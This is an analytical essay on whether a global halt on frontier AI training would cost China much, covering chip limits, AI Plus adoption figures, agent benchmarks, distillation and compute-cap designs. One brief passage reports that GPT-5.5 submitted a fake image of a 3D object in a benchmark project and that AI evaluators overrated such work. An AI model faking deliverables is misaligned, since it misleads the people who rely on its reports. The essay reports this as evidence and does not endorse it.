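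Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, says that AGI is a certainty and that the ultimate goal is superintelligence. Early in 2025 the company committed 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) to cloud and AI hardware over three years, more than its total capital spending in the previous ten years. That is about $17.5 billion a year, while the four biggest American cloud companies have announced a combined $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, by Chan's count, an average of more than $160 billion each.

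None of these sums is a training budget. Alibaba's hardware can train models or run them for customers, and the split between the two matters more here than the total. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, told the Beijing summit that meeting delivery requirements already used the vast majority of the team's compute. DeepSeek spends less, but Liang reportedly puts most of its resources into research on more capable models. Alibaba's large budget could therefore buy less frontier training than one would expect from the total.

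Not every Chinese company shares these ambitions. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has said that today's best AI is far from AGI, and the start-up 01.AI has backed away from building foundation models. Martin Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, told Thompson that Chinese developers are more serious about AGI than most people believe, though he called this an outlier's view. He also said that these developers see themselves as fast followers who let American companies deal with the hard problems first.

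The distinction between companies and the state matters because Beijing, not DeepSeek, would sign a halt. Liang told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent", but ChinaTalk advises against taking that literally, since the Party could coerce a small laboratory. The companies' goals are good evidence of what China would build if nobody stopped it, which is half of what we need to calculate the gain it would forgo under a halt. They are much weaker evidence of how hard the government would fight to let the companies continue.

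### Preference or constraint?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which makes it harder to tell whether China is emphasizing wide use by preference or because its access to the frontier is limited. Chan's Brookings commentary describes the Chinese approach as "partly driven by necessity".

Suppose two companies have the same aims, and each needs 8,000 chips to serve its customers and uses the rest for training. If the first has 10,000 chips, it puts 20 percent of them into training. If the second has 100,000, it puts in 92 percent. Someone who looked only at the percentages would think the first company cared about applications and the second about the frontier, but they differ only in how many chips they have.

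Chinese developers describe their situation similarly. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said at Davos that "we don't have the luxury to just scale up the compute". Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the main Chinese AI conference, found that laboratories still want more high-end chips, although they have reorganised their work around the shortage. Engineers also have to spend time adapting models to Chinese chips. The shortage qualifies Johnson's claim that frontier work and diffusion do not compete. The two may support each other as policies, but they compete for chips, because a chip running a model for customers cannot be used for training at the same time.

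Yet the chip controls cannot fully explain China's focus on wide use. American Affairs traces Beijing's interest in applied AI to the 2015 Internet Plus plan, which emphasised cars, factories and homes seven years before the controls. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate also pointed out that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough on paper for several clusters of 100,000. The chips went into small, scattered clusters, many of them partly idle, and the sceptic concluded that China lacked belief in AGI more than it lacked chips. This is suggestive, but chips of different types and owners are hard to combine, so the total overstates what one developer could have used.

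Researchers' habits may also matter. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent, told the Beijing summit that people in China prefer safer problems. Once someone has shown that a method works, Chinese teams can usually reproduce it within months. Far fewer will work on a problem like continual learning, where nobody knows whether a solution exists, and more chips alone would not change that.

A shortage of chips can also shape what people believe. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge through contact with the physical world, and China has the factories and robots for that. Americans, who have more chips, tend to expect it from software that improves itself. Both groups may be sincere, but the Chinese view could change if chips became plentiful. So even if China really does prefer applications in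 2026, that preference might not last through a halt of ten or twenty years.

Because of the chip shortage, AI Plus is weak evidence of how much China would give up to reach the frontier. China would also lose less from a ban on building much better models if the shortage would have kept its developers from building them anyway. It would still lose whatever it gains from following, copying and distilling other countries' advances, and it would lose more if Chinese chips improved during the halt.

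What China does when it can get more chips would be the clearest evidence of whether it prefers wide use or lacks the chips to pursue the frontier. There has already been a partial test. After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect the domestic chip industry. If Beijing had wanted the strongest possible models as soon as possible, it would probably have let Chinese companies buy all they could. But it might still want to reach the frontier later, without depending on Nvidia. If Chinese factories begin to produce good chips in large numbers, the share used for training will be better evidence.

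While chips remain scarce, the best evidence of China's priorities is who gets them. ChinaTalk's debate named a radical centralisation of resources as one development that would change its verdict, but there is little evidence of that so far. City governments spread compute vouchers among many firms, and Liang reportedly told investors that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to the bigger internet companies. If Beijing took chips from AI Plus projects and gave them to one or two frontier developers, that would be much stronger evidence than a phrase in a five-year plan, because Beijing would be giving up something it has publicly promised. But outsiders might not see such a move. ChinaTalk notes that nobody has a high-confidence estimate of China's total compute, because satellite images of data centres do not show which chips are inside or how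 heavily they are used.

How Beijing treats its own best models would be easier to observe. Reuters reported in July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. With such limits, China would lose foreign customers and some of the open-source influence that the State Council asked for in AI Plus. If Beijing accepted that loss to keep a frontier model at home, it would show that it values the frontier for more than cheap factory tools.

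## How far has deployment got, and how much value is left in existing models?

The argument that a halt would cost China little also depends on existing models holding a lot of value that its economy has not yet used. In 2026 Chinese state bodies published adoption rates ranging from about 10 percent to over 80 percent. The lowest is the most useful here because it is the only one about large models inside firms, and it suggests that most Chinese manufacturers have barely begun to use them. So most of whatever value existing models hold for industry is probably still unused. Its size in yuan is far less certain, because none of the rates measures output.

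### From 80 percent to 10 percent

The highest rate comes from the NDRC, the state planning body, which puts the "overall penetration rate" of AI in China's key industries at more than 80 percent (Xinhua, *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application*, 2026). Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's high-tech department, had already announced the figure in July, according to *China's AI-Related Industries to Grow More Than 30 Percent This Year*, a report for state television by Zhu and Zhang (2026). Neither report lists the key industries or defines penetration.

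The industry ministry, MIIT, gives a much lower figure. Wei Wei, head of its science and technology department, told a Beijing conference in early December that more than 30 percent of manufacturers above the official size threshold use AI, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). The threshold is 20 million yuan (about $3 million) in annual revenue, so the figure excludes the small workshops that make up most of China's manufacturers.

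A research centre under MIIT has published more detail, which Ma and Wang (2026) reported for Xinhua in *AI Use in Key Manufacturing Scenarios Passes 34 Percent*. The table lists the centre's two rates with the others, along with the newest count of generative AI users, from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC).

| Rate | Body | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | NDRC | July 2026, repeated in December | AI in "key industries", with no unit given |
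| Over 50% | CNNIC | June 2026 | People who use generative AI, as a share of the population |
| 34.2% | Research centre under MIIT | First half of 2026 | AI in "key scenarios" in manufacturing |
| Over 30% | MIIT | December 2026 | Manufacturers above the size threshold that use any AI |
| 10.6% | Research centre under MIIT | First half of 2026 | Manufacturers above the size threshold that use large models |

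The NDRC and MIIT could both be right if they measure penetration differently. Suppose an industry has 100 firms and the 15 largest produce 80 percent of its output. If only those 15 use AI, the penetration rate is 15 percent by number of firms and 80 percent by output. An official could also count a whole industry as using AI once anyone in it does, and the rate would then be 80 percent if eight out of ten industries had at least one user.

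The adoption rate also depends on which industries are counted. Sun Xin, an engineer at a research academy under MIIT, explains in China Daily's *AI integration improving productivity across sectors* (2025) that AI spreads first where firms are already digital. Search, social media and online shopping came first, then finance, healthcare and transport, then manufacturing and energy. A list of key industries that included many banks and internet platforms would produce a far higher rate than a list of factories.

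Officials have a reason to prefer the measure that makes deployment look further along. The United States Studies Centre (USSC), a research institute in Sydney, points out that the State Council set a tight deadline for its undefined penetration targets. Sheehan asked several people, including Chinese specialists in law or policy, what those targets refer to, and got different answers.

Even MIIT's 30 percent is hard to follow over time. In RTHK's *AI 'is now at the core of China's industrial strategy'* (2026), the minister, Li Lecheng, says that more than 30 percent of large industrial enterprises had adopted AI by the end of 2025. On 7 July a ministry official again used the figure for industrial enterprises, which include mines and power companies, according to Yicai's *AI Use Among Larger Industrial Firms Has Passed 30 Percent* (2026). Less than two weeks later the ministry's chief engineer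 applied it to manufacturers alone, as Yicai reported in *More Than 30 Percent of Larger Manufacturers Used AI in the First Half* (2026). "More than 30 percent" could mean 31 or 39, so these statements don't show whether adoption rose during the year. The research centre's figure for key scenarios, which rose by 5.5 points in a year, is better evidence of change.

The two lowest rates in the table also cover different technologies. Kong and Li (2026) report in *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* that Chinese manufacturers use AI to inspect products, listen to machines for signs of wear, schedule work and detect anomalies. Much of that work runs on small systems trained on images, sounds or sensor readings, which a halt to frontier training would hardly affect. If more than 30 percent of the larger manufacturers use some AI and 10.6 percent use large models, then at most about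 a third of those using AI use large models, the technology that a halt would freeze.

The count of smart factories also shrinks when limited to those described as using AI widely. At a press conference on 3 November, Wang said that China had more than 56,000 smart factories, according to National Business Daily. China Daily reports that Wang put the number of "advanced-level" smart factories at more than 10,000 at the same event, and described AI as widely used in these for inspection, monitoring and fault diagnosis.

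### More than 700 million users

People in China have taken up AI much faster than factories have. CNNIC counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the whole population, according to Newsgd's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln*. Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) reports 602 million users by December, or 42.8 percent of the population. That was 53.5 percent of the country's internet users. The number of users passed 700 million in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026).

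China gained users fastest in the first half of 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 model became famous, adding 266 million. It added 87 million in the second half and about 100 million in the first half of 2026. The latest number is an estimate, as Wang Sibei (2026) noted in Xinhua, so the small pick-up in growth may not be real.

Most of this use is light. *China's Generative AI Users Exceed 700 Million* (People's Daily, 2026) reports CNNIC figures showing that 76 percent of users ask questions, 47.8 percent work on pictures or videos, and 37.6 percent work on text. Only 32.5 percent use AI for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides, but that is still about 230 million people. An office worker who drafts minutes on a phone counts as a user even if the employer hasn't adopted AI, which is one reason personal use is so far ahead of use by firms. Some employers are therefore getting value from AI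 that industrial statistics don't capture.

Handing whole tasks to AI is much rarer. Zhu and Zhang report more than 20 million visits a month to office agents, or about one visit for every 35 people who use generative AI. Wang told the November press conference that agents in finance, logistics and foreign trade can now review contracts, file customs and tax forms, and assess insurance claims, but did not say how many firms let them do so.

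### Comparison with the United States

Fortune reported in December 2026 that a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau surveys, and that the share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. MIIT's 30 percent is higher than the American average, but it excludes small businesses, which the Census Bureau includes. If 100 of 1,000 manufacturers were above MIIT's size threshold, and 30 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest used AI, the overall rate would be 7.5 percent. The 5 percent is invented because MIIT's figure gives no rate for small firms, but almost any plausible number would put the overall Chinese rate far below 30 percent.

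All the Chinese rates above come from state bodies, two of which are in charge of carrying out AI Plus. The closest thing to an outside check is older and covers only part of the economy. After DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, state-owned enterprises and local governments announced one after another that they had adopted its models. A few months later ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, carried an assessment that called this adoption "shallow, narrow, and slow", which Sheehan cites as a reality check.

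### From adoption to output

A firm can use AI without producing much more. China Services Info's *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (2026) reports that a battery maker's defect rate fell from 0.3 percent to 0.05 percent after it installed image-recognition models to inspect its production line. Cutting defects by five-sixths is valuable for a product that can catch fire, but it raises usable output by only about 0.25 percent, because 99.7 percent of the batteries were already good. The case also favours the view that existing models are enough for some jobs, since a perfect inspection model could remove only the last 0.05 percent.

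Research on Chinese firms is often about older technology. Liu Weilin and Li Xuejia, for example, studied the effect of artificial intelligence on manufacturers listed on China's mainland stock exchanges between 2011 and 2019, but they measured it by how many robots each firm used. They found that robots increased both the amount and the quality of innovation, partly because firms ran more efficiently and changed their mix of labour and equipment. The effect was stronger where competition was weak and firms had more market power.

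The study is reasonable evidence that Chinese manufacturers can benefit from automation, but poor evidence about language models. Its data end three years before ChatGPT, and factory robots in 2015 mostly repeated movements that an engineer had programmed. The study also measures innovation, which may or may not raise output per worker.

For large language models, the better evidence comes from outside China, and it suggests that output rises slowly as use grows. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 percent. Models improved a great deal over the same period, so model quality is probably not the main thing holding the other companies back. However, this share doesn't reflect the size of the effect, so a company whose gain grew from 1 percent of profit to 5 percent would count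 the same in both years.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found a similar gap in software. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it, and those steps did not speed up as much. A Chinese factory has more such steps than a software firm, and some involve safety inspectors and heavy machinery.

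AI is nevertheless already adding to Chinese growth, mostly through the manufacturing of AI equipment. The National Bureau of Statistics said in October that AI applications were boosting manufacturers of chips, servers and smart devices by creating demand for their products, according to China.org.cn's *AI applications expand, fueling China's economic growth* (2026). Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, told China Daily that AI's contribution to growth will depend in the short term on investment in computing infrastructure. A new data centre adds to GDP in the year the builders finish it, even if its customers never become more productive. So AI-related growth figures are weak evidence that China has begun to realise the value of existing models.

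### How much is left?

The share of existing models' value that remains unused is easier to estimate than the total amount. Suppose every large manufacturer could eventually gain the same percentage of output from existing models, and the 10.6 percent that use them have achieved half of that gain so far. If these firms are average in size, the sector has achieved about 5 percent of the possible gain and 95 percent remains. But early adopters are probably bigger than average. If they account for 40 percent of output, the sector has achieved 20 percent of the possible gain and 80 percent remains.

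The value left in existing models depends on how much each firm would gain from using them fully, and there is no good Chinese figure for that. If full use would raise manufacturers' output by 1 percent, 80 percent of the gain is worth 0.8 percent of output; if it would raise output by 10 percent, that share is worth 8 percent. The second premise is therefore very likely true if it means that China has used little of what existing models offer, but unproven if it means that the value left is large compared with what better models would bring.

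The pace of adoption gives a rough idea of how long it would take to use up the value left in existing models. If AI use in key manufacturing scenarios keeps rising by 5.5 points a year, it will climb from 34 percent to 70 percent in six and a half years and to 90 percent in about ten. New technologies often spread slowly at first and faster in the middle, so this projection is more likely too slow than too fast. But firms need time after adoption to change how they work. A two-year halt would end long before Chinese manufacturers had got the full value from today's models, but a twenty-year halt probably would not.

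### Two cases for AI Plus

AI Plus is supposed to speed this up. In September 2025, two weeks after the plan came out, Sheehan set out a bearish and a bullish case for it. The bearish case starts with funding. In earlier technology campaigns, Beijing named a priority, local officials spent money on it, and private investors followed. But local governments have lost much of their income from land sales, and government revenue fell from about 25 percent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 percent in 2025. Private investment had fallen too, with Chinese AI companies raising about $25 billion in 974 deals in 2021 and $8.6 billion in 510 deals in 2024. After years of erratic policy, many investors were reluctant to follow the government into another new industry.

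The bearish case also rests on how hard AI is to deploy. Under Internet Plus, a restaurant could easily join a delivery platform and start taking orders and payments. Putting a language model into a company's internal systems, or robots into a production line, takes skilled staff or a specialised start-up, and the start-ups need the investment that had dried up. The companies Beijing can most easily mobilise are state-owned enterprises, which are not known for technical talent or speed.

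In the optimistic case, Sheehan argued that the richest cities are also the most advanced in AI and can still afford to experiment, and that private firms will copy a use of AI elsewhere once these cities show it is profitable. Investment had fallen for reasons that may be temporary, such as the crackdown on technology companies and the pandemic lockdowns. China's laboratories and factories are also close together, which shortens the time between a failed trial and the next attempt. The plan gives local officials political cover to try things that may not work. It may also encourage judges to let developers train on more copyrighted material, and it could speed up science, though Sheehan did not claim to know what holds scientists back.

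Sheehan leaned towards the bearish case, expecting documents like this one to have most of their effect in about two years. Fifteen months on, the evidence from factories mostly supports this view. Growth of 5.5 points a year is steady, but not a surge. Investment has returned to at least some developers. DeepSeek's $7 billion funding round in 2026 was nearly as much as all Chinese AI companies raised in 2024. However, Sheehan was mainly worried about start-ups that integrate AI into other businesses, and a large investment in a company pursuing AGI does little for them.

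Ding's "diffusion deficit", China's supposed weakness at spreading new technologies, would also lead us to expect factories to adopt AI slowly. Sheehan disagrees, arguing that China has used diffusion over the past twenty years to move from simple manufacturing to advanced products, and that its present trouble comes from a weak economy and a policy method that no longer works as well. The research centre's figures give Sheehan some support. Digital tools are now common in research and design at 86.3 percent of firms, in management at 81.4 percent and in production at 69.5 percent, so an earlier generation of technology has spread widely among Chinese firms.

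The growth in personal use since the end of 2024, from under 18 percent of the population to over half, is also evidence against a general deficit. But a phone app needs no integration, and Ding's argument depends most on small and medium-sized firms, where the official figures are weakest because many of these firms fall below MIIT's size threshold. If a survey found that small Chinese manufacturers use large models at close to the rate of similar American firms, it would be hard to argue that the deficit applies to AI.

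### Would the obstacles give way during a halt?

The argument that a halt would cost China little depends as much on what holds firms back from using AI as on how many have started. If the obstacles lie outside the models, China can work on them while frontier training is stopped. Yang Chao told China Daily that the main obstacles to wide use of AI in manufacturing are strict requirements for data and reliability, the variety of production settings, and cost, rather than the limits of large models.

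Data is probably the easiest of these to improve without better models. CNNIC counts more than 120,000 high-quality datasets in China already. According to Global Times, the National Data Administration has guided 106 leading organisations and 140 pilot organisations in working out what training data they need. All of this work could continue under a halt that allowed industrial fine-tuning.

Integration would take longer. Kong and Li write that model suppliers use different software interfaces and chips, so a customer who changes supplier has to pay for much of the integration work again. Common standards would help, and the NDRC plans to write more of them and to classify uses by type, according to Yicai. The NDRC has also set up more than 30 pilot bases, and state-owned firms have opened over 1,000 of their own operations to AI projects. At the base in Jinan, the software company Inspur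 Yunzhou is working on 20 demonstrations of AI in industrial software, after finding that existing products are hard to use and don't account well for factory conditions.

A halt might even help deployment. Sun Xin says that developers now update some models every few weeks instead of every few months. A factory may spend a year connecting, testing and certifying a system, only to find that a much better model is on sale, which gives managers a good reason to wait. They would have less reason to wait if they knew that models would stay roughly the same for several years.

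In its manufacturing plan, MIIT wants a new group of service companies that understand both AI and a particular industry, and the Internet Society of China has started a programme to train people in deployment. These are sensible responses to Ding's point about ordinary engineers, but people need years of training and work experience to understand language models as well as an industry such as steelmaking.

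Funding is the least predictable factor, because if training stopped, developers and investors could move money to applications or lose interest in AI altogether. Local governments would have no more money than before. A fall in data centre spending would also hurt economic growth for a time, since that spending is a large part of what AI now adds to the economy.

Reliability doesn't fit Yang's division between models and everything else, because either a better model or more checking can improve it. Suppose a model reads 10,000 machine logs a day and gets 1 percent of them wrong. A factory can add checks and staff to find the 100 daily errors, or it can wait for a model that makes ten. Better models could also reduce the other obstacles, for example by writing the software that connects an agent to a twenty-year-old control system. Sheehan counts technical advances that make integration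 cheaper among the few things that could make AI Plus succeed. Under a halt, Chinese engineers would have to do more of the integration work themselves.

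## Which AI Plus uses need better models than exist today?

Existing models can already do much of the office work, customer service and inspection that the AI Plus plan calls for. They are not yet reliable enough for most jobs that require an AI agent to work unsupervised for hours. General-purpose robots need better hands and more training data as well as better models. A halt would therefore leave a good part of the plan's value available, which is the argument's third premise. How much of that value China could get depends on whether firms could keep adapting existing models and making them cheaper.

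The existing models available to most Chinese firms are Chinese. The strongest American models are closed, and the best Chinese ones trail them by several months. Test results for the newest American models therefore overstate what a Chinese factory or ministry could use when a halt began.

### Uses that existing models can serve

A model that makes mistakes can still be useful if somebody checks its work or if its mistakes do little harm. Document handling usually meets that condition. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found models close to human level on writing, web search and administrative tasks. The paper dates from October 2025, and Chinese developers have had more time since then than they usually take to catch up. Agents in China already review contracts and fill in customs and tax forms.

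The best evidence that Chinese models are good enough for customer service is that Airbnb, an American company, uses Alibaba's Qwen for its service agent when it could have paid for an American model. Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had called Qwen fast, capable and inexpensive.

Inspection needs even less model capability. The image-recognition models that cut defects at the Chinese battery maker are far smaller than a chatbot. The limit is often data, because a factory that makes few defective parts has few pictures of them to train on.

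Tutoring needs a model that knows the subject, and such models have become very cheap to use. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scores 75 percent on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science at $0.0004 a question, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). An earlier OpenAI model could reach that score in January 2025, but it cost $0.30 a question. A school curriculum is much easier than that test. But answering questions isn't the same as teaching, and whether pupils learn more depends largely on how schools use the tutor.

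Assisted diagnosis belongs with these uses because the doctor makes the final decision. A model that picks out suspicious scans can save a radiologist time even if it is sometimes wrong. This argument is based on how the work is organised, which is weaker evidence than a trial in Chinese hospitals would be, and it wouldn't justify letting a model diagnose patients alone.

### Agents and industrial control

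The State Council wants AI agents in widespread use by 2027, but today's models often limit what agents can do. In one test, 18 models had to complete simulated nine-hour workdays, handling changing responsibilities and following an organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 other models each completed less than 20 percent. If each day's result were independent of the others, the best model would complete all five days of a working week about 16 percent of the time.

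Epoch AI ran a similar experiment on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the models by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. A few weeks later, Hong tested six models, including two newer ones, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). An agent that does two-thirds of a job can help the person who does the rest, but it can't fill a post that an employer has failed to fill, which is one of the uses the plan sets out for agents.

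Engineers can already build AI systems that control a single industrial process, such as the furnace controller at Baowu. A general model running a whole production line would need to be more reliable than one that drafts reports for a clerk to correct, because its mistakes can cause damage that nobody can undo, such as a burst pipe. Engineers can reduce the risk by restricting what the model may do, adding automatic shut-offs and requiring a person to approve unusual steps. So firms could put agents into many factories during a halt, but they would have to pay for more supervision than they would like.

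### Science and robots

Scientific discovery no longer needs better models, at least where the work consists of reasoning, calculation or design. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in tests before release, the two models solved two open problems in black hole physics, designed three working electronic devices from scratch and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. In chemistry, medicine and materials science, laboratories still have to run experiments, and the speed of those experiments limits how much a better model can add.

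Science is still the area where China might lose the most from a halt. A better model adds little to customer service once an agent answers nearly every question correctly, but research can keep benefiting because a stronger model can take on problems that a weaker one could not solve. China would also start the halt without the models that achieved these results.

General-purpose robots are further from routine use. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, but the car makers Xiaomi and NIO are still experimenting with humanoids on assembly lines, according to Chan. Developers of language models could collect trillions of words from the internet, but no comparable record exists for physical tasks, such as how much force a hand needs to plug in a cable. Local governments in China have therefore helped set up laboratories where human operators produce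 training data for robots. This data collection could continue during a halt, as could work on motors, sensors and robot fingers.

Better general models also help robots interpret camera images and break instructions into steps. Anthropic reports "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" for its November models, which are not built specifically for robots. Chan considers American companies such as Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind the leaders in robotics models, although China is better placed to manufacture the machines. A halt that covered robotics models could therefore leave China with excellent robot factories but without the models the robots need to do much.

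### From 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months

The faster frontier models are improving, the more a halt would set back the uses that need better ones. The Remote Labor Index suggests they are improving fast. For the index, Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 freelance projects, most of them from professionals on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, product design, video animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The score, called the automation rate, is the percentage of projects in which they judge that a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good.

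The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025 on the index, which the Center for AI Safety runs with the company Scale AI. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent, according to Xinzhiyuan's *AI Work Rankings* (2026), a Chinese report on an update from the center. In November Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

This does not mean that models became 16 times more capable, because a project counts only if all of it is acceptable, which turns a modest improvement into a large jump. Suppose each project has 20 parts that can go wrong independently. An agent that gets each part right 83 percent of the time will complete about 2.4 percent of projects, and one that gets each part right 96 percent of the time will complete about 44 percent. Epoch AI found that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has risen in a straight line since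 September 2024, by about 14 points a year. The jump in completed projects is still real in economic terms, because employers pay for finished work.

Some of the rise came from the software around the models. In the July round, a second agent played a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent faulty work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Xinzhiyuan reports that Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project and the other models up to $50. A halt on training would not prevent Chinese companies from building such set-ups or spending more on each task. But AI checkers can miss faulty work. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with a model, the scores for GPT-5.5 were almost three times too high. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a fake picture of a 3D object, which an evaluator could detect only by opening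 the 3D model file.

The index has little to do with most factory work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out physical labour and projects that require dealing with other people. The second exclusion also removes much of what hospitals, schools and government offices do. The index is more relevant to product design, which the State Council lists among the industrial uses of AI, and to the software and business services that manufacturers buy. But failures matter less in design work, because a company can reject a bad drawing and order another, while a hospital or power station often can't tolerate even one failure.

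An American model holds the record. If Chinese models trail by four to eight months, the best of them would probably score between 4 and 16 percent, about what the leading American models scored between March and July. A freeze that let China catch up would then leave much more value available than a cap that kept Chinese developers near their present level.

### Progress that China gets from abroad

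Some of the AI that Chinese firms deploy began as research in American laboratories. Chinese developers read the papers and copy proven methods. They also build on American open-weight models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that they have adopted these models extensively. Through distillation they can also learn from closed models, paying at most for their queries and not for the underlying research. A worldwide halt would stop new advances from reaching China in these ways, so an estimate of China's loss based only on its own training budgets would be too low.

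Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official familiar with talks in Chengdu in July told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. In the same report, carried by AsiaOne, two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer. Chan calls the distillation campaigns serious but told the House committee that they "do not fully explain" Chinese progress, since distillation can improve a model only so far. Chan points to published innovations such as DeepSeek's sparse attention, which cuts the computation and memory a model uses and has also been adopted by Z.ai. Other researchers can check these methods, so the view that distillation is one factor among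 several has better support.

Distillation probably matters more for the small, cheap models that factories use, and these don't always need the newest teacher. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to write plans for teams of AI agents and then using those plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work, according to AsiaOne. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because a Chinese team pays for a hard answer once and can then use it repeatedly in training. Under a halt, today's American models could remain useful teachers for years, as could China's own. Chinese developers would lose the next generation of teachers, but they may lose some access anyway as American companies get better at blocking them, and that part of the loss shouldn't be counted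 as a cost of the halt.

### What would stay legal?

AI Plus depends on a steady supply of adapted models, and the rules for these models would depend on how a halt was designed. The table shows how three designs would apply to the main kinds of work. The 10²⁴ column follows the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

| Work | Freeze at today's capability | Cap at 10²⁴ FLOP | Cap at 10²⁷ FLOP |
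|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a firm's data | Legal unless the result beats the best existing model | Legal up to 10²³ FLOP | Legal |
| New small model for one industry | Legal | Free below 10²² FLOP, with approval above that | Legal |
| Robot model | Depends on whether robot skills count as capability | Same limits, with research exempt only if the model counts as narrow | Legal |
| Compressed copy of an existing model | Legal | Legal | Legal |
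| New, cheaper model of equal capability | Legal | Legal with approval, if training stays under the cap | Legal, perhaps with a licence |

Fine-tuning would stay well below the compute limits in all three. A hospital group fine-tuning a 72-billion-parameter model would need about 230 billion tokens of training data to reach the strict draft's ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. Training small industry models would also stay below the limits, by a somewhat smaller margin. Training a billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is too little to require approval.

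Fine-tuning can also recover some of the progress that a halt would prevent. Jin and colleagues compared official releases of open models with versions that other developers had fine-tuned from them. In every size class, the best fine-tuned versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests. The advantage was largest for small models, which factories can most easily afford to run. Some of that advantage may be luck, since the best of many versions can score well by chance, and some developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

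Robots would cause more argument. A welding robot would presumably fall under the strict draft's exceptions for narrow applications, but a humanoid that can carry out any spoken instruction is much less narrow. Developers often take an existing model that understands images and text and train it further on recordings of movement. Inspectors would have to decide whether the result was a better robot or a better general model.

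The strict cap would also affect a kind of cheap model that AI Plus needs. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 15 gigabytes and can run on a good home graphics card. Pretraining such a model can use up the whole 10²⁴ FLOP that the cap allows. Epoch AI found that the best open models for consumer hardware trail the frontier by a year or less, but they keep up only because developers keep training new ones. Distillation might reduce the computing needed to train them, but the strict draft also limits research, so Chinese developers might have to rely on the methods they already know.

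### Would existing models keep getting cheaper?

The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. Roodman (2026) calculated this for Epoch AI in *The plunging price of thought*, using the cheapest way to reach set scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. None of the tests covers factory or office work, so the figure is only a rough guide to what a Chinese firm would save. If prices kept falling at anything like that rate, firms could afford many uses that are too expensive today, even without better models.

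The fall in prices would slow under a freeze. According to Roodman and Bye, the price of a new performance level drops about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern on the same PhD-level science test, where the price of the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year and that of the lowest only 1.7-fold. With no new levels appearing, every price would eventually be in the slower phase.

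Gundlach and colleagues put the overall price decline for leading models at 5- to 10-fold a year, using prices up to November 2025. They attribute about 3-fold of it to better algorithms, including distillation and better training data, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Dividing the overall decline by 3 leaves a fall of about 1.7- to 3.3-fold a year that doesn't depend on better algorithms. Many of the algorithmic savings reach customers through newly trained models, so they would continue under a freeze on capability but only partly under a strict cap.

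A task that costs 100 yuan today would cost about 0.6 yuan after two years at the 13-fold rate, 4.5 yuan at the 4.7-fold rate and 35 yuan at the 1.7-fold rate. Even the slowest rate would bring a large saving, though it could turn out smaller because competition can squeeze profit margins only so far. Nils Lehr, commenting on the article by Roodman and Bye, also pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so some of today's prices are subsidized, and a halt might end those subsidies.

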